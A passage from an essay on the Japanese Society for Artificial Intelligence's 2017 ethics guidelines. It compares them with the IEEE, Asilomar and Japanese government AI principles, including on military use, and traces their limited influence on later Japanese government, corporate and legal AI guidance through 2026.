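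The IEEE's 2016 draft had twelve pages on autonomous weapons. The committee's central demand was "meaningful human control", under which a commander who understands the situation on the ground controls each attack. It called developing weapons without such control unethical if people expected to use them offensively or to kill. A human operator had to control the critical functions of any system for use against people. The committee also wanted tamper-proof records of who authorised what, and markings identifying each weapon's owner.

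This did not amount to a ban on military research. The title, "Reframing Autonomous Weapons Systems", troubled people at the Japanese workshops. One said that "reframing" gave the impression of accepting the weapons, and a media participant asked why the IEEE did not simply prohibit them. A media participant, possibly the same one, added that Japanese people had not had this debate and needed to see the basic principles before they could agree or disagree. A computer scientist objected that this was politics and no longer technology.

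The government council seems to have met the same difficulty. One member told Wright that the council had debated a "uniquely Japanese" principle explicitly prohibiting the military development or use of AI, in line with the constitutional article renouncing war. Most of the other members hesitated, and the member called it "really scary to write that kind of thing in an official Japanese document". The council dropped the proposal to keep the principles acceptable internationally. This is one anonymous member's recollection from a 2021 interview, but it is consistent with the published Social Principles, which have no clause on military use.

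### One case under four documents

Suppose a JSAI member publishes a computer vision system that recognises people and vehicles, then learns that a company is adapting it to select targets for a weapon.

Under the JSAI guidelines, she has not broken the rule against using AI to harm people, because she never intended any harm. But she should warn society of the danger and try to prevent misuse. The guidelines do not define misuse, and a company with a lawful defence contract would deny that this was misuse. The final text also leaves the method to her, whereas the 2016 draft would have given her a procedure, starting with a demand for an explanation from whoever was responsible. If she reports the company, her fellow members should strive to see that she does not suffer for it. Their support might matter a good deal in Japan, where one scholar at the workshops thought American-style encouragement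 of whistleblowing would be impossible.

The Asilomar Principles give her less guidance. As a designer she has "a responsibility and opportunity" to shape how people use and misuse her system, but the principles don't specify any step for her to take. Principle 18 gives her a reason to object to an arms race but no criterion for judging this weapon. Principle 16 might even help the company, since it only requires humans to choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions to AI, and a general could choose to delegate the selection of targets.

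The IEEE's 2016 draft would give her the most practical help. Following it, she would ask the company whether a human operator will keep control of each attack. If not, and the weapon is for use against people, the draft treats the work as unethical. If so, it allows that her contribution to a human decision "may act as a justification" for her research. It also recommends that professional organisations help members find out whether their work breaks humanitarian law, so she could ask JSAI for advice, if JSAI had such a service. The draft's other duties come too late for her, because she should have considered the foreseeable misuse of her system before publishing it, and knowing one's customer is of little use once anyone can download the code. The 2019 edition would give her only a general principle that creators must guard against misuse.

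The Social Principles mostly concern people other than her. Under them, policy makers and managers should understand that someone could misuse AI intentionally, and the "appropriate stakeholders", who may or may not include her, should take responsibility for the consequences, "depending on the nature of the problem". For anything more specific, the document refers developers to their own principles, which in her case would be the JSAI guidelines. With the ban that the council dropped, she would at least have known that the company was in the wrong.

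## What influence did they have on later Japanese AI ethics?

Some of the people who wrote the government's AI principles had also written the JSAI guidelines, so the government's drafters almost certainly knew about them. The later government texts cover much of the same ground, but it is much harder to show that they borrowed anything from JSAI. The best evidence about how the drafters worked suggests that they looked to foreign sources.

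### The same people

The communications ministry convened its Conference toward AI Network Society in October 2016. In July 2017, five months after JSAI announced its guidelines, the conference published the AI R&D Guidelines, a draft set of principles for AI developers. The ministry's undated list of members, apparently from 2017, includes five of the nine members of JSAI's Ethics Committee. Matsuo, Hori and Nishida were on the main conference. Matsuo, Ema and Takeda were on its subcommittee for development principles, and Hori was the subcommittee's technical adviser.

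They were heavily outnumbered. The conference had 34 members and the subcommittee 38, including law professors, practising lawyers and executives from NEC, Fujitsu, Google and IBM. As the only technical adviser, Hori probably had the best chance of introducing JSAI's ideas, but we can't tell from his title what he advised.

The link to the Social Principles is less certain. According to the World Economic Forum's profile *Arisa Ema*, she was a member of the Cabinet Office council that wrote them. She is the only Ethics Committee member confirmed to have been on the council, though there may have been others. The council had more known overlap with the ministry's conference. The council's membership list for April 2023 includes at least six people from the conference, among them Osamu Sudo, who chaired both. Wright describes the Social Principles as essentially a consolidation of the ministry's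 earlier guidelines, so anything they share with JSAI's text may have come through the ministry.

Matsuo and Ema later took more senior roles. The Cabinet Office's *AI 戦略会議 構成員名簿* ("List of Members of the AI Strategy Council") names Matsuo as chair and Ema as one of the seven other members. The prime minister attended the council's first meeting, in 2023. In August 2026 Matsuo was still on the ministry's conference, which Hori and Nishida had left, and Ema and Takeda belonged to its study group on AI governance.

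Wright suggests that this overlap exists because relatively few people in Japan work on these issues. If so, the government might well have invited the same professors even if JSAI had never published guidelines.

### What the government had in writing

The clearest documentary evidence concerns the 2016 draft rather than the final guidelines. The reference materials of the Cabinet Office's Advisory Board on AI and Human Society include *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, which JSAI's journal published in September 2016. All nine members of the Ethics Committee signed the article, and Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues explain in a footnote that it gives an opinion on which the committee had more or less agreed. It lists the ten headings of the June 2016 draft code, so the board had an outline of JSAI's rules before Article 9 existed.

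It did, however, have an early version of the idea. In a passage about who is responsible when a self-driving car crashes, Matsuo and colleagues report that the committee had discussed a new legal category, the "artificial person" (*jinkōjin*), alongside natural persons and corporations. The committee imagined that AI systems with this status might compete on safety, as corporations compete for profit. Nishida made a similar comparison with corporations at the 2017 meeting.

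The article also suggested that Japan might become known internationally as a country that uses AI for peaceful purposes. The Social Principles include neither suggestion.

The ministry's conference also had the final text in writing, because Kukita, who was on the development subcommittee too, named all nine articles in a 2017 survey for the conference. But a document in a committee's files is weak evidence of influence unless somebody recorded using it, and neither the article nor the survey has such a record.

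### Which ideas carried over?

The table follows four values and the demand on AI itself through the three texts.

| | JSAI guidelines, February 2017 | AI R&D Guidelines, July 2017 | Social Principles, March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Separate article | Separate principle | Separate principle |
| Security | Separate article | Separate principle | Separate principle |
| Fairness | Separate article | Part of the principle on ethics | One principle with accountability and transparency |
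| Accountability | In the English heading of Article 7 | Separate principle | One principle with fairness and transparency |
| Duties of AI itself | Article 9 | None | None |

The AI R&D Guidelines have nine principles and JSAI's text has nine articles, probably by coincidence. The other principles are collaboration (meaning that AI systems can connect and work together), transparency, controllability, safety, and ease of use. Wright counts safety among the government's additions, which is a little unfair to JSAI because Article 5 of its text already covered safety.

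The ministry's experts could have first met the ideas of fairness, privacy and accountability in JSAI's draft of June 2016, which used them as headings months before the IEEE or the Future of Life Institute published anything comparable. But the ministry had begun its own discussions in 2015, before JSAI had a draft, and its experts would not have needed JSAI to see that privacy matters.

Article 9 would have been much better evidence, because it is so unusual that its presence in a government text would have clearly indicated JSAI's influence. It disappeared within five months, even though Nishida, who had pushed for it, was a member of the conference that left it out.

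One of Wright's interviewees, who had helped draft the ministry's principles, recalled that computer scientists argued humans would not be able to control AI in future, while legal scholars said humans must control it. The group settled on abstract soft law that everyone could accept. A clause about machines as members of society would presumably have reopened the dispute.

The other account, which concerns the Social Principles, comes from Takehiro Ohya, a law professor at Keio University who was on both the conference and its subcommittee. In *From AI Principles to Practice* (Ema, Gal and colleagues, 2021), a special issue of JSAI's journal, Gal reports Ohya's view that the emphasis on "human-centric" AI was meant to bring Japan closer to Western ideas about AI's place in society.

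### Where the drafters looked for models

In 2021, Wright interviewed three experts who had served on the committees behind the government's principles. A member of the ministry's conference told him that the conference had combined existing international principles, including those of the IEEE and the Future of Life Institute. A member of the Cabinet Office council described much the same method for the Social Principles and concluded that they reflected no specifically Japanese values.

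Three people are a small sample, and they were recalling events from several years earlier, but the minutes support what they said about the council. Wright found that members had closely compared their proposed wording with foreign texts such as the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. The values that JSAI and the government share may therefore have reached the government from abroad.

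Two interviewees disagreed about the origin of one possible Japanese contribution, the idea of an "AI network society" in which people and AI systems are interconnected, but neither traced it to JSAI. One thought it came from a Japanese way of thinking that separates people and AI less sharply than Western thought does, which would put it close to the spirit of Article 9. The other attributed it to a fight among three ministries over who should "own" AI. On this account, the communications ministry stressed networks because they were its business, whereas AI as an industry or a technology would have belonged to one of its rivals.

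Wright nonetheless reports that the ministry's conference drew on JSAI's Ethics Committee to help set its agenda. This is the most direct claim of influence anyone has made, and it is compatible with the interviews, since the committee could have suggested topics while most of the answers came from foreign documents. The claim is plausible given who attended, but Wright cites no document for it and does not say which agenda items came from JSAI.

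Some of the influence may also have run from the government to JSAI. In January 2016 the government's Fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan called on "the government and academic societies" to draw up ethical guidelines when advances in research made them necessary. Wright describes the plan as continuing an emphasis from the JSAI guidelines, but the plan came out about five months before JSAI's draft and more than a year before the final text. JSAI had already set up its committee by then, so it was not simply obeying the plan, but its guidelines were still something official policy had asked learned societies to produce.

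JSAI's committee and the government both worked under the label ELSI, meaning the ethical, legal and social implications of a technology. webあかし's *第12回 ELSIとデジタル立憲主義* (2026) ("ELSI and Digital Constitutionalism") traces the term to the Human Genome Project in the United States. JSAI did not introduce this approach, since Japan's basic plan for 2006 to 2010 had a section on these questions years before JSAI's committee existed.

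All three of Wright's interviewees believed that the Japanese government's texts had influenced the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in May 2019. Even if they are right, JSAI contributed indirectly to those principles only if it influenced the ministry, which is the least certain step in the argument.

### JSAI after 2017

JSAI's committee stayed active, but its work seldom centred on the guidelines. Ema named the 2021 special issue after the opening chapter of the IEEE's First Edition and invited people from organisations abroad to describe how they were putting principles into practice. She chose only women as authors. Her introduction noted that women made up only 13.8% of the members who produced the Social Principles, and one article, by Mia Shah-Dand, is titled "The Diversity and Ethics Crisis in AI". Seven years after the cover with the cleaning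 robot, the journal was directly addressing women's place in the field, which the guidelines had not done.

Gal's article in the issue quotes the stricter English version of Article 9 in full. She argues that it gives AI a chance to become part of society and so helps make AI's presence there seem normal. Her other examples of AI's acceptance in Japan include a chatbot, modelled on a seven-year-old boy, that received residency status in Tokyo's Shibuya ward. She does not connect any of these examples to JSAI, and they show that Article 9 was in keeping with this acceptance, but not that it changed anything.

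Between August 2021 and June 2026, JSAI posted Ethics Committee notices about prizes for work on ELSI, a symposium on AI creativity and copyright, a message on large generative models (April 2023) and a set of recommendations for the society's fortieth anniversary (June 2026). None announces a revision of the guidelines, and the 2017 articles remain unchanged. Matsuo had made demand from members and the public the condition for a review. Apparently that demand never came, or the committee did not act on it.

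Some researchers used the guidelines as a reference point. In *人工知能研究者として私たちがすべきこと* ("What We Should Do as AI Researchers"), an essay addressed to fellow AI researchers, Hiroshi Maruyama cites them alongside the IEEE's ethical guidelines as universal norms for the profession. He treats the JSAI guidelines as a starting point that everyone can take for granted, then turns to three tasks that he considers more urgent: describing the technology accurately, thinking about its realistic dangers, and facing uncomfortable questions that AI research raises. The first task is very close to JSAI's Article 6.

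### Companies and industry

Fujitsu published its own AI principles, the Fujitsu Group AI Commitment, in March 2019. *Initiatives for AI Ethics* (Nakata, Araki and colleagues, 2020), an article about these principles, lists 13 major sets of AI principles, including the Asilomar Principles, Ethically Aligned Design, Sony's guidelines and two Japanese government texts, but not JSAI's guidelines. Fujitsu might have been expected to look to JSAI, since the company is one of Japan's largest technology firms and has worked on AI for more than thirty years.

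Fujitsu developed its commitment with AI4People, a European forum of which it was a founding partner. AI4People had compared six sets of principles and condensed them into five principles: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and explicability. The first four come from medical ethics. Fujitsu then considered these principles in relation to the groups it deals with, such as customers, society and employees, and derived five promises of its own.

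Yet one passage in the article closely resembles Article 9. Nakata and colleagues define AI ethics as the "rules that AI must follow in collaborating with humans". They took the form of this definition from the Japanese Nursing Association because they reasoned that an AI system serves people much as a nurse does. Fujitsu therefore came to the idea of rules for the machine itself through nursing, without mentioning JSAI, though the similar wording could easily be mistaken for JSAI's influence.

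Industry bodies also seem to look to the ministries. The introduction to *会員企業によるAI倫理に関する取組* (2026) ("Member Companies' Work on AI Ethics"), a booklet from Japan's electronics industry association, JEITA, gives the communications and economy ministries as its Japanese examples of bodies that have published AI guidelines, and does not mention JSAI. This makes commercial sense, because the ministries' guidelines are written for businesses and JSAI's for individual researchers.

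### Law and guidance up to 2026

According to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026) ("Japan's AI Legislation"), a law firm newsletter, Japan's AI law came fully into force on 1 September 2025. Only one of its 28 articles in effect addresses companies, and the law sets no penalties. Most practical guidance is in soft law. The government's AI headquarters adopted a guideline under the law in December 2025, and the latest version of the AI Guidelines for Business dates from March 2026. In July 2026 the cabinet approved a new basic plan that commits the government to keep reviewing the whole system, including the law.

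The communications and economy ministries produced the first version of the guidelines for business in 2024 by merging their earlier guidelines. The economy ministry had written its own to help companies put the Social Principles into practice. There is no known link of this kind to JSAI's text. It is still unclear whether the law's official guideline or the guidelines for business cite JSAI, but One Asia Lawyers' summary of the current rules does not mention it.

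Article 9 does not seem to come up in recent Japanese debate either. The closest thing to a discussion of it is *倫理委員会特別企画「2050年の人とAIのあるべき共生社会について考える」* (2025), a session on how people and AI ought to live together in 2050, which the Ethics Committee held at JSAI's annual conference on 29 May 2025. Takeda, from the original committee, organised it with Satoshi Kurihara and Hiroshi Nakagawa, who had both served on the ministry's development subcommittee in 2017.
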